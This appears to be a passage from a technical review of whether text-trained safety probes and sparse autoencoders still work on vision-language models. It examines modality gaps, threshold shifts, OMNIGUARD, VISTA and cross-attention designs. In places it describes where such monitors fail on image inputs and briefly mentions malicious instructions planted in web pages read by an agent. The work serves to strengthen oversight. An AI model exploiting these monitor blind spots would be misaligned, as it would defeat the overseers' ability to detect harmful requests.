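An accuracy of 50% indicates guessing only if half of the prompts are harmful. In the image set, the 500 SafeBench prompts are all harmful. The other 500 come in equal parts from two subsets of VLGuard, a safety dataset of pictures with requests. One subset pairs harmless pictures with harmful requests, and the other uses harmful pictures. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues describe samples from both subsets as harmful instructions. If that description is taken literally, the image set has no harmless prompts. Its "accuracy" would then be coverage, so 50% would mean that the probes caught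 half of the harmful prompts, and there would be no false-alarm rate for comparison.

The reported pattern doesn't fit this reading very well. If every prompt is harmful, a head scores close to 0% when its scores all move to the safe side of the threshold and close to 100% when they all move to the other side. Accuracy should therefore vary widely across the 1,024 heads, but nearly all of them scored near 50%. A large move in either direction would give 50% on a balanced set, so perhaps the set contained harmless prompts that the paper's description leaves out. Li and colleagues report neither an AUROC for this set nor separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts, so the question remains open.

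### A shifted score or a lost signal

Even with a balanced set, accuracy alone would not distinguish a constant shift in the scores, as in the earlier example, from a probe direction that carried no information about harm. The table compares the two cases, again with invented numbers. The threshold is still 2.33 and the standard deviation is still 1, but harmful text now scores 4 on average and harmless text 0. In the last row, both classes average 0.

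| Input | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Accuracy on a balanced set | Harmful caught after resetting the threshold to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 95% | 1% | 97% | 95% |
| Images, scores shifted by −2 | 37% | Almost none | 69% | 95% |
| Images, scores shifted by +2 | Almost all | 37% | 81% | 95% |
| Images, scores shifted by −4 | 1% | Almost none | 50% | 95% |
| Images, no signal | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% |

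The last two rows have the same accuracy and coverage but call for very different remedies. After a shift, an overseer can set a new threshold for images without any harmful examples, by collecting some harmless image prompts and using the score that only 1 in 100 of them exceeds. If the direction carries no signal, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the harmful prompts also flags 95% of the harmless ones, so the overseer needs a different probe.

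### The same model with the errors counted

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B and reported the two kinds of error separately. They collected harmful and harmless prompts with images, then made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. Linear probes trained on the text versions reached about 90% accuracy on text in the middle layers and about 60% on the image versions. The probes classified about 95% of the harmless image prompts as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones, so coverage was about 30% and the false alarm rate was about 5%.

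These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the problem was a shift. The estimate assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and that on text the probes made errors equally often in both classes. An accuracy of 90% then means that the average harmful and harmless text prompts were 2.6 standard deviations apart. On images they were only 1.1 apart. The average harmful prompt had moved 1.8 standard deviations towards the safe side, and the average harmless prompt only 0.4. A constant shift would have moved both by the same amount. The best possible threshold for images would raise accuracy to about 71%, still well below the 90% on text. This suggests that LLaVA-1.5 has both problems, a shift and a partial loss of signal.

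Zou and colleagues also trained new probes on the image prompts, but these reached only about 65%. This suggests that no linear probe could recover most of the missing information from the last-token activations they read.

They then tried to correct the shift inside the model with a method called ShiftDC. It captions the picture, runs the request through the model again with the caption in place of the picture, and compares the two sets of activations. It then removes the part of the difference that lies along the direction separating harmful from harmless text. On one benchmark, this reduced the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered from 69.3% to 39.7% when the harmful words were printed in the picture. This is good evidence that the component along that direction affects the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the image activations still contained the information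 that a request was harmful, because the correction gives the component exactly the value it had for the caption, so the caption may have supplied what the image activations lacked.

Adding a picture also shifts the activations of other models. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) examined three layers in each of five models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each of these layers, the shift had a consistent direction, which was much the same for harmless pictures and attack pictures and partly overlapped with the refusal direction found on text. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack pictures moved the activations further than harmless ones did, which fits the unequal movement in the estimate above.

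An AUROC for a text probe on image inputs would avoid the threshold problem. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, report one for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a different task. They planted malicious instructions in web pages read by an AI agent. Probes trained on instructions in the page's text scored 0.512 on instructions shown in a screenshot (0.5 is chance). But the test covered only 20 browsing sessions, and the probes were poor even on their own kinds of text, where they scored 0.71 and 0.77 and tended to rank harmless inserted text above malicious text. The probes may never have learned to recognise malicious instructions, in which case they had nothing to transfer to images.

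### Probes trained on images

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* that training a probe on images helped a great deal, which it should not have if the information were missing from LLaVA-1.5. They fitted linear probes to each attention head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using harmless prompts and prompts from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark in which the pictures usually carry the harmful content. With a tenth of the data for training, the probes on more than half of the heads exceeded 80% accuracy.

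A few heads did well even when the probe had only two training examples. Zheng and colleagues call them "safety heads". Switching off 32 of them reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 15% and left its general ability almost unchanged. The model therefore seems to use the information in these heads, but not reliably enough to refuse.

The researchers then combined the outputs of the best heads into one classifier, which was 93.1% accurate on MM-SafetyBench. With it, the model answered 3.6% of the harmful prompts and 90% of the harmless ones. On VLGuard, the classifier was 98.4% accurate, and a version trained only on MM-SafetyBench was still 88.6% accurate on VLGuard.

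These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 65% that Zou and colleagues got from probes trained on images in the same model. One possible reason is that Zheng and colleagues picked out the most informative heads, while Zou and colleagues read the full activation vector after each layer. Accuracy also depends on which tokens a classifier reads. On MM-SafetyBench, a classifier that read the last token was 95.4% accurate, while one that read an average over all tokens was 67.1% accurate.

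The other possible reason is the test data. In the MM-SafetyBench comparison, harmful and harmless prompts differ only in their pictures, and Zheng and colleagues found that the image encoder's activations alone could separate them with 93 to 94% accuracy. A classifier could do this by recognising dangerous objects, or by recognising how the benchmark's makers produced the harmful pictures. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked five other image benchmarks for shortcuts of the second kind. In VLGuard, simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe scenes with an AUROC of 0.989, without a language model.

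But colour can't explain the whole VLGuard result. Many of the dataset's pictures appear with both a harmless and a harmful request, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that a classifier using only the picture could reach an AUROC of at most 0.721 over all the prompts. A classifier with 98.4% accuracy must also use the request, which is openly harmful in many of these prompts. It could therefore combine a shortcut for pictures with ordinary detection of harmful text, without detecting whether the content of a picture makes a harmless request dangerous.

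The question about mixing two bottles requires that last ability. Zhang and colleagues tested for it with groups of four prompts, which combine a safe or hazardous scene with a request to describe something or to do something. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture or only the request can rank the unsafe prompt first in at most half of the groups. Linear probes at the last token ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2, a smaller model, so the information was clearly present in these two newer models. Nobody has yet reported the same test on LLaVA-1.5.

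When Zhang and colleagues took probes that worked well on one image benchmark and applied them to another without refitting, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Resetting the threshold can't fix such poor ranking. Training a probe on images is therefore not enough to make it work on images in general.

### OMNIGUARD: choosing a layer where modalities agree

A different approach is to look for a layer in which text and images already have similar representations, and to put the classifier there. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, do this with a measure they call the Universality Score, or U-Score. They take *N* matching pairs, such as a picture and its caption, run both members of each pair through the model, and average the activations over all tokens at a given layer. Let *e*ᵢ be the resulting vector for caption *i* and *l*ᵢ the vector for its picture. Then

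*U* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ) − (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ).

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The first term is the average similarity of matching pairs, and the second is that of mismatched pairs. For example, if matching pairs average 0.60 and mismatched pairs 0.45, the U-Score is 0.15. Without the subtraction, a layer in which all vectors point in similar directions would get a high score even if it did not distinguish a dog from a bridge.

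For pictures, Verma and colleagues used 517 examples from a general benchmark, and the score peaked at layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B. For sound, they used 636 recordings with transcripts, and the score peaked at layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni. They then trained a separate small neural network for each kind of input, using the activations at the chosen layer.

| Input | Model and layer | Training data for the classifier | Reported accuracy |
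|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 57 | 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, with translations | 86.22% over 53 natural languages |
| Images | Molmo-7B, layer 22 | 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless pictures with requests | 88.31% |
| Sound | LLaMA-Omni, layer 21 | The English text prompts, converted to speech | 93.09% |

The image classifier was trained on images, so its accuracy does not show that a text-trained classifier would work on them. The sound classifier took its labels from text prompts, but its training activations came from speech. Extending a monitor to speech this way is easy, because a speech synthesiser can read any labelled prompt aloud. There is no equally simple way to turn prompts into photographs. Printing the prompts in pictures would cover attacks like SafeBench's, but not a picture of two unlabelled bottles.

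The 88.31% figure is an average over eleven sets of image attacks, so it is closer to the share of attacks caught than to ordinary accuracy. The main results include no false-alarm rate for harmless pictures, and the classifier may lean towards flagging because 85% of its training examples were harmful. Results ranged from 100% on several sets to 0.4% on pictures of requests written in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

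The paper's closest test of transfer is between languages. Verma and colleagues trained the text classifier on half of their 73 languages, 20 of which were ciphers, and it averaged 81.88% on translated benchmarks in the others. An equivalent test for images would use a classifier trained on text at layer 22 of Molmo-7B. A high U-Score is a reason to expect that classifier to rank images decently, but not to expect its threshold to be correct, because a layer can have a high U-Score and still have a wide modality gap. If all image vectors shift by the same amount, the cosines of matching and mismatched pairs change by similar amounts, and subtracting one from the other to compute the U-Score removes most of the effect.

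### Narrowing the gap while training the adapter

Developers could also try to reduce the gap itself. LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two stages. The first trains only the adapter, using captioned pictures, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. The second trains the model to follow instructions about pictures. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that the gap appears in the first stage and largely persists through the second. Across a handful of adapter models, the gap's sizes after the two stages had a correlation of 0.93. Models with a wider gap also tended to answer harmful prompts more often, with correlations of 0.78 for the gap after the first stage and 0.71 after the second. With so few models, these correlations are only suggestive.

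Their intervention provides stronger evidence. They added a penalty to the first stage, equal to the average squared distance between the image tokens and the text tokens of each example:

*L* = *L*(caption) + *α* · (1/*mn*) Σₐ Σ_b ‖*v*ₐ − *t*_b‖².

Here *v*ₐ is one of *m* image vectors as it enters the language model, *t*_b is one of *n* text vectors, and *α* keeps the two parts of the loss at a similar size. In ordinary LLaVA training, image and text vectors are more than 30 times as far apart as text vectors are from one another. The penalty brought them much closer, and the gap stayed smaller through the second stage. Without any safety data, the penalty reduced the rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3% and left general performance about the same.

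Yang and colleagues measured the model's answers but did not fit probes. The penalty shrinks the gap *g*, so it should reduce the shift in a text probe's scores, which is *w* · *g*. It is less clear whether the penalty would also restore the lost part of the signal, because it pulls every image token towards every text token in the example, and vectors can move closer to text without becoming easier to sort into harmful and harmless.

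### After further training, and on new prompts

The second stage of LLaVA's training also changes the language model, so the worry about the robots applies here too: joint training can change what a signal means without any visible sign. For text models, at least, the change seems to be mild. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was an instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples selected with the help of a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompts used to train the probes.

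Geometry explains much of this. If the direction rotates by an angle *θ* and nothing else changes, a linear probe keeps cos *θ* of the separation between the two classes, or 87% at 30 degrees. The probes did somewhat better on the fine-tuned reasoning models, keeping 88 to 98%. These models all kept their base model's architecture and took only text as input, so the result does not show what happens when developers attach an encoder.

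The probes' thresholds were much more fragile than their directions. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the training benchmark. At those thresholds, the same probes caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in another text benchmark, OR-Bench. Coverage fell about as low as the 30% that Zou and colleagues measured on images, even though the prompts were still text and there was no further training. A fall in coverage on image prompts is therefore evidence about images only if researchers also test the same requests as text, as Zou and colleagues did with their captions.

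## Frozen language models with a linear adapter: reading image tokens with text-trained tools

Researchers had to fit their safety probes on LLaVA-1.5 itself, because its developers had retrained the language model to answer questions about pictures, and a tool built for the original Vicuna might no longer have worked. A stricter version of the adapter design avoids this problem by freezing both the image encoder and the language model and training only a linear map between them. The language model then processes text exactly as it did before, so any probe or labelled feature made for it still works on text. Because the language model hasn't changed, if such a tool fails on a picture, the image tokens either lack the information or hold it in a form the tool can't read.

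### What a sparse autoencoder does with unfamiliar input

Several of the experiments use sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few labelled features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the strength of feature *i* for an activation *x* is

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

and the approximation is

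*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the direction that stands for the feature. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖,

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes active features costly, so for any one token nearly all of them end up at zero. Researchers then label each feature, often with another model's help, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

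Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some features also responded to images, including one that was active on both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and photographs of it. This was an early sign that text-trained tools might work on images, but it rested on selected examples. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size or how it takes in images, so outsiders cannot tell whether an adapter or joint training produced the overlap.

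Researchers can measure how much image tokens overlap with text activations by running a text-trained autoencoder on the image tokens and recording the reconstruction error and the share of features that are active. Both are low for text like the training data and tend to rise for unfamiliar input, because no small set of text features adds up to the new vector. High values therefore show that a vector is unlike text activations, though it may still carry information. Even when both values are low, the active features may be the wrong ones, so researchers also have to compare the features' labels with the image.

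### Gemma 2: a match in the later layers

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) made all three measurements in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP, a widely used image encoder, to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google chat model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter, using LLaVA-1.5's training data. The resulting model worked but was weak, answering 39.6% of the questions in GQA, a benchmark about pictures, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

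Google had already released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders trained on text for every layer of Gemma 2. Venhoff and colleagues applied them to the 256 image tokens of each picture. As a baseline, they wrote out the relevant visual information as text and ran it through the same language model. The baseline is useful because Google trained the autoencoders on the base version of Gemma 2, so they fit the chat version closely but not perfectly.

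In the early layers, the image tokens had higher reconstruction errors than text and activated more features. Both measures fell to text levels at around layer 18. To check the features' labels, the researchers discarded features that were active on a large share of inputs, took the three strongest remaining features across all of a picture's tokens, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the picture. The match rate rose steeply across the layers and also levelled off around layer 18.

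The label test is lenient, since one match out of three anywhere in the picture counts as a success, but the three measures agree. On this evidence, an overseer who wants to monitor a text feature such as "chemical hazard" on pictures should read it in the last third of the network, and an alarm at layer 5 would be close to useless.

### Llama 3.1: no match at any depth

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements with three image encoders and three frozen language models. In the two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters), image tokens again came to resemble text only in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, image tokens never came to resemble text. Their reconstruction error stayed high, too many features stayed active, and few labels matched the picture at any layer.

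The two papers therefore agree about Gemma and disagree only about whether its pattern holds for other models. Llama is a clear counterexample, but its autoencoders came from a separate project, Llama Scope, so they could account for part of the difference from Gemma.

Kravets and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call VISTA. While training the adapter, they add the autoencoder's error on image tokens to the usual loss:

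*L* = *L*(answer) + (1/|*M*|) Σ ‖SAE_*l*(*e*_*l*) − *e*_*l*‖²,

where *e*_*l* is an image token's activation at layer *l*, SAE_*l* is the autoencoder for that layer, and the sum runs over a set *M* of layers, in practice the first five. The adapter then learns to produce vectors that text features can describe. With this loss, image tokens matched text on error and sparsity from the first layer in every language model tested, including Llama. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the DINOv2 encoder, the rate of label matches roughly tripled. This is the more convincing result, because the added loss rewards accurate reconstruction and not correct labels.

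To test whether the language model uses these features, Kravets and colleagues took the image tokens covering one object in each of 100 photographs, added the text direction for a different object, and asked the model to describe the picture. With VISTA and DINOv2, the model named the new object and left the rest of the scene intact in 59 cases, and named it but invented other details in 28. The edit failed in the remaining 13. With an ordinary adapter, it failed in 97 cases. In another example, the model was asked whether a dog was safe to approach, and adding a "danger" direction to the dog's image tokens changed the answer from yes to no. So at least some text directions have the same meaning in this language model when they appear on image tokens.

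The results depended heavily on the encoder. With CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 and many of its relatives use, VISTA failed in 89 of the 100 replacements, worse than the ordinary adapter's 78. This is probably because CLIP spreads information around the picture. The token with the strongest "cat" feature lay inside the cat's outline only 20% of the time with CLIP, compared with 93% for DINOv2. An alarm that covers the whole picture could still work under these conditions, but a tool meant to show an investigator which bottle is hazardous could not.

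VISTA takes about 200 to 290 hours on one graphics card, much less computation than building new autoencoders. According to Kravets and colleagues, Gemma Scope took about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and relabelling the features for the smallest Gemma 2 would need around half a million model queries. VISTA's effect on performance varied. On GQA, Llama with DINOv2 rose from 41.0% to 51.6%, while the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with CLIP fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. The main limitation for oversight is that the developer has to train the adapter with VISTA, so the method doesn't help an outsider read a model that already exists.

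### Comparing image tokens with words in context

Another family of tools needs no training. The best known, the logit lens, takes the matrix that turns a model's final activation into word scores, applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, and lists the highest-scoring words. A related method, the embedding lens, finds the vocabulary entries whose input vectors are most similar to an activation.

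Both methods compare a vector from the middle of the network with vectors from its input or output end. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LATENTLENS* that it is better to compare it with words in context. They ran about 3 million short picture descriptions through the language model and stored activations from eight layers. To read an image token, they find the stored activations most similar to the token's own, measured by cosine similarity, and look up the words they came from. A patch showing a clock tower might return "clocks" from the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks".

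The logit lens, the embedding lens and LatentLens were tested on nine combinations of a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, joined by a small trained network. For each of 100 patches, GPT-5 saw the picture and the method's top five words, and the patch's token passed if GPT-5 judged that any of the words described the patch or something related to it. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of the image tokens in early layers passed. With LatentLens, the pass rate for nearly all the combinations stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer. Averaged over the nine combinations and six released models, the pass rates were 68% for LatentLens, 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens.

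GPT-5 also accepted words for things elsewhere in the picture, so these rates don't measure how often the words correctly described the patch itself. But the test did not pass everything. LatentLens scored about 12% near the start of training, when the connecting network had seen only 800 captioned pictures. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases. Replacing the small network with a linear map changed the score by only 0.2 percentage points, so the finding also holds for the simplest adapters.

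One of their examples shows why the logit lens does badly. On a picture of the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato". The logit lens uses the model's final matrix, which predicts the next token, so it returns plausible continuations of what the image token contains, in this case "couches" and "couch potato".

### How much of the blindness belongs to the tool

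The findings contrast most sharply for Llama. Kravets and colleagues found no alignment at any depth between Llama 3.1 and DINOv2. For the closely related Llama 3 and the same encoder, Krojer and colleagues found 7% of image tokens readable with the logit lens and 77% with LatentLens. The two studies used different models and adapters, but the gap between the lenses appeared within a single model, so at least there, the low logit lens figure mostly reflects the tool's limits.

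Vector length may explain part of the disagreement over autoencoders. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine combinations, often 10 to 100 times as long, and that the longest occurred with Llama 3 and Qwen2. If an image vector points in the same direction as a text vector but is ten times as long, and the autoencoder's proportional error is the same for both, its squared error is 100 times as large for the image vector. A feature that activates when *w* · *x* exceeds 5 will activate on the image vector if the text vector scores above 0.5, so many more features become active. Both warning signs, higher error and more active features, therefore appear even though no information is missing. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it avoids this problem.

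A constant displacement between image and text vectors could explain Llama's poor label matches, because it would strengthen the same few features in every picture. Vector length alone can't explain them, since multiplying a vector by ten hardly changes which features are strongest. Krojer and colleagues found something similar in three released models, where a handful of stored text activations were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. In November 2026 they reported a correction that removes any constant displacement by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, separately for images and text. With this correction, the share of readable tokens in the three models stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers.

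Image tokens at the input of the language model most resembled text activations from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16. They then changed little through the middle layers, where their cosine similarity to their starting values often stayed above 0.8, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. This could also explain the late alignment in Gemma. An autoencoder for layer 2 learned from text the model had barely begun to process, while image tokens at that layer already resemble text from later layers. One could test this by applying a middle-layer autoencoder to early image tokens, after adjusting for length.

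Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" in Gemma 3 4B, subtracted the average over 100 other words, and adjusted the pixels of a grey picture until its activations at the same layer pointed in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5 to identify the picture, with a hint about its category. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons. It recognised almost nothing at layers 15 and 20, although pictures made with another model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such gap. These rates are lower bounds, because a failure may only mean that the search for a picture went wrong.

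| Work | Language model | Adjusts for length? | Subtracts an average? | Where image tokens resemble text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma 2, frozen | No | No | From about layer 18 of 26 |
| Kravets and colleagues, ordinary adapter | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, frozen | No | No | Late in Gemma, nowhere in Llama |
| Krojer and colleagues, main experiment | OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2, frozen | Yes | No | All layers |
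| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3, trained on images | Yes | Yes | From layer 1, with a gap in the middle |

Early image tokens contain a good deal that text-based methods can read, provided the method allows for differences in length, displacement and layer. This is encouraging for anyone building a new monitor, but a text probe already in use has a fixed layer and threshold and doesn't adjust for any of these differences. Wybitul and colleagues found that in early and late layers of Gemma 3, photographs of apples were reliably closer to the word "apple" than photographs of oranges were. But the similarities varied widely from layer to layer and had different scales for different words, so a threshold fixed on text would have failed even where the ranking was correct.

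### When the language model is fine-tuned too

Few released systems keep the language model frozen, because frozen models perform worse. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rate captions out of 10. Their nine frozen combinations averaged 6.0, while Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, scored 8.5. Using a linear map as the adapter also lowers performance. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected the same frozen encoder and language model in several ways. A linear map scored 0.29 on a standard caption metric, and a two-layer network scored 0.47.

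After the language model is fine-tuned, tools trained on its text are no longer guaranteed to work. If an autoencoder made for the original model has a high error on pictures, the cause may be the pictures, the new weights or both. The simplest control is to run the same autoencoder on text in the fine-tuned model. If its error is higher than it was on text in the original model, the new weights are at least partly responsible. Linear safety probes kept most of their ranking ability when developers fine-tuned text models, but that is weak evidence about autoencoders, which depend on thousands of separate thresholds. Venhoff and colleagues leave fine-tuned models to future work.

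Fine-tuning the language model doesn't seem to make image tokens less like language. When Krojer and colleagues trained it along with the connecting network, the share of readable tokens rose by 5.5 points from 72.3%. The training task mattered much more. Training the model only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture lowered the share by 30 points, or by 34 with the language model frozen. Image tokens seem to resemble words because the model was trained to describe pictures in words, so a text-based tool might be able to read much less in a robot's model trained to output movements.

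Before the November correction, LatentLens's results varied widely across the released models tested, averaging 86% on Molmo-7B-D, between 55% and 62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33 to 35% on two models with more than 30 billion parameters. Image tokens also changed much more inside Qwen2-VL than in the frozen models. Their similarity to their starting values fell from 0.96 to 0.10 there, so a tool adjusted for image tokens at one layer may not work at another.

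An overseer can rebuild LatentLens for a fine-tuned model in about 13 hours by running the same descriptions through the new weights. Autoencoders are harder to replace. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes new ones trained on 1.5 billion tokens of mixed image and text activations, but anyone who wants labels for their features has to create new ones. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that some features in LLaVA-1.5 respond to the same concept in images and text, though they call this finding preliminary and have not measured how common such features are.

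### Information that the model has but does not use

Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words they read from image tokens affect the model's answers. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) address this in *Encoded but Unused*, using two released models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, such as the colour of a traffic light. When a model answered wrongly, they tested whether its image tokens contained the right answer.

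Their probe uses the logit lens in a way that avoids much of the lens's weakness. At each image token on the object, it measures the fraction of rival answers that rank below the correct one. For example, if the correct answer is "red", it might rank 900th in the whole vocabulary, with "yellow" 1,500th and "green" 2,000th. A list of the top five words would contain no colour, but "red" still ranks above both rivals and scores 1. Comparing rivals also cancels any displacement that raises or lowers all the colour words equally. A simple classifier then combines the scores from all layers. Combined with a second probe that checks whether the model has located the object, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

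The probes found the correct answer in the image tokens for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let *μ* be the true share of errors in which the information was present, and *q* the chance that the probe reports nothing when the information is absent. The probe reports nothing in at least (1 − *μ*)*q* of the errors, so

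*μ* ≥ 1 − P(nothing reported)/*q*.

Nobody can measure *q* directly, so the researchers estimated it by adding noise to the object in the pictures. They assumed that the probe reports nothing at least as often when the information is absent as it does on the noisy pictures. For LLaVA, the probe reported nothing in 15.6% of errors, and the published bound of 77.5% implies a *q* of about 69%. The bound for Qwen was 61.0%.

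Increasing the attention that text positions paid to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the answer and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors in the first group remained.

The questions were simple ones about visible properties, and the probe was given the object's location and the possible answers, which a safety monitor would not have. Still, the result affects how an overseer should interpret an alarm, because an alarm can be right about the picture and yet poorly predict what the model will say.

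## Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision: images that enter through cross-attention

The adapter models described so far all place the image at separate positions in the sequence. A cross-attention design instead adds image information at the text positions, so every activation in the language model belongs to a text token. A tool fitted on text is therefore still applied to text positions, but the image changes the activations there, and they may no longer resemble the ones the tool was fitted on.

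### Flamingo's gates

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, started from frozen language models with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The blocks that they added between the frozen layers let each text position query the picture, condensed into 64 vectors. The first half of a block computes

*x*′ = *x* + tanh(*a*) · CrossAttn(*x*, *v*).

Here *x* is the activation at one text position, *v* is the set of image vectors, and *x*′ is the activation that the block passes on. CrossAttn turns *x* into a query, compares the query with a key made from each image vector, and returns a weighted sum of the image vectors (after a learned linear map), with the best matches weighted most. At the word "mix", for example, most of the weight might go to the part of the photograph that shows the bottles' labels. The gate *a* is a single number that each block learns, and tanh keeps its effect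 between −1 and 1. Training starts with *a* = 0, so the block at first adds nothing, because tanh(0) = 0. If *a* grows to 0.5, the block adds 46% of the cross-attention output.

The second half of the block, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, is a feed-forward layer with a gate of its own:

*x*″ = *x*′ + tanh(*b*) · FFN(*x*′).

The largest Flamingo has 12 of these blocks among 80 frozen layers, with the first block before the first layer. In the smallest Flamingo, which has a block before every layer, all the gates opened soon after training began, and deeper gates tended to open wider. Alayrac and colleagues warn against reading much into this trend, because the size of the vectors before gating may also vary with depth.

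Both the gates and the freezing improved results. In a short training run of the smallest model, removing the gates lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable. Training the language model along with the new blocks lowered the score to 62.7, which the researchers attribute to the model forgetting what it had learned from text.

### What freezing preserves

If a user sends only text and the added blocks contribute nothing, each frozen layer receives the same vectors as in the original language model and computes the same output. Every activation and next-token probability is therefore identical to the original. Text probes and sparse autoencoders keep working on text with their thresholds unchanged, as they do in the adapter models with a frozen language model.

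Freezing the language model is not quite enough to keep its text-only output unchanged. After training, the gates are open, and the feed-forward half of each block would change the text vectors even without an image, because its only input is *x*′. The software therefore has to skip the blocks or close their gates when there is no image. The Flamingo paper claims exact equality with the original model only at the start of training. *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds that an operator can switch the gates off for text-only tasks, so text performance cannot get worse.

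The guarantee also ends when the user attaches any picture. If someone adds a holiday photograph to a harmful written request, the blocks switch on and change the vectors of the words that follow the photograph. The text probe then receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, even though all the harm is in the words. An overseer should therefore test harmful text with harmless pictures as a separate case.

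### How Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta described its method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and released two vision models that September, with 11 and 90 billion parameters. The image encoder gives each patch of the picture a vector of 7,680 numbers, which combines features from six of the encoder's layers. Meta's engineers combined these features because they had found that encoders of this type lose fine detail about location. Larger pictures go in as several tiles. The models have no condensing module like Flamingo's, so the text positions can query every patch.

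The engineers put a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. In the experimental version with 405 billion text parameters, these layers added about 100 billion more. Training went through several stages.

| Stage | Language model | Image encoder | Cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on about 6 billion image-text pairs | Frozen, base weights | Trained | Trained |
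| Training at higher resolution on about 500 million images | Frozen, base weights | Trained | Trained |
| Fine-tuning on conversations about images | Frozen, instruction-tuned weights | Trained | Trained |
| Reward model, used to rank answers | Frozen, from the text reward model | Trained | Trained |
| Training on human preferences | Meta mentions training only the vision adapters | Not specified for this stage | Trained |

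Between the second and third stages, Meta replaced the base language model with its instruction-tuned version. The cross-attention layers, which had learned to write into the base model's activations, now had to work with a model that had different weights. Meta reports no score from immediately after the swap, but they were evidently still a useful starting point for the third stage. This fits the finding that linear probes trained on a base text model mostly still work after instruction tuning.

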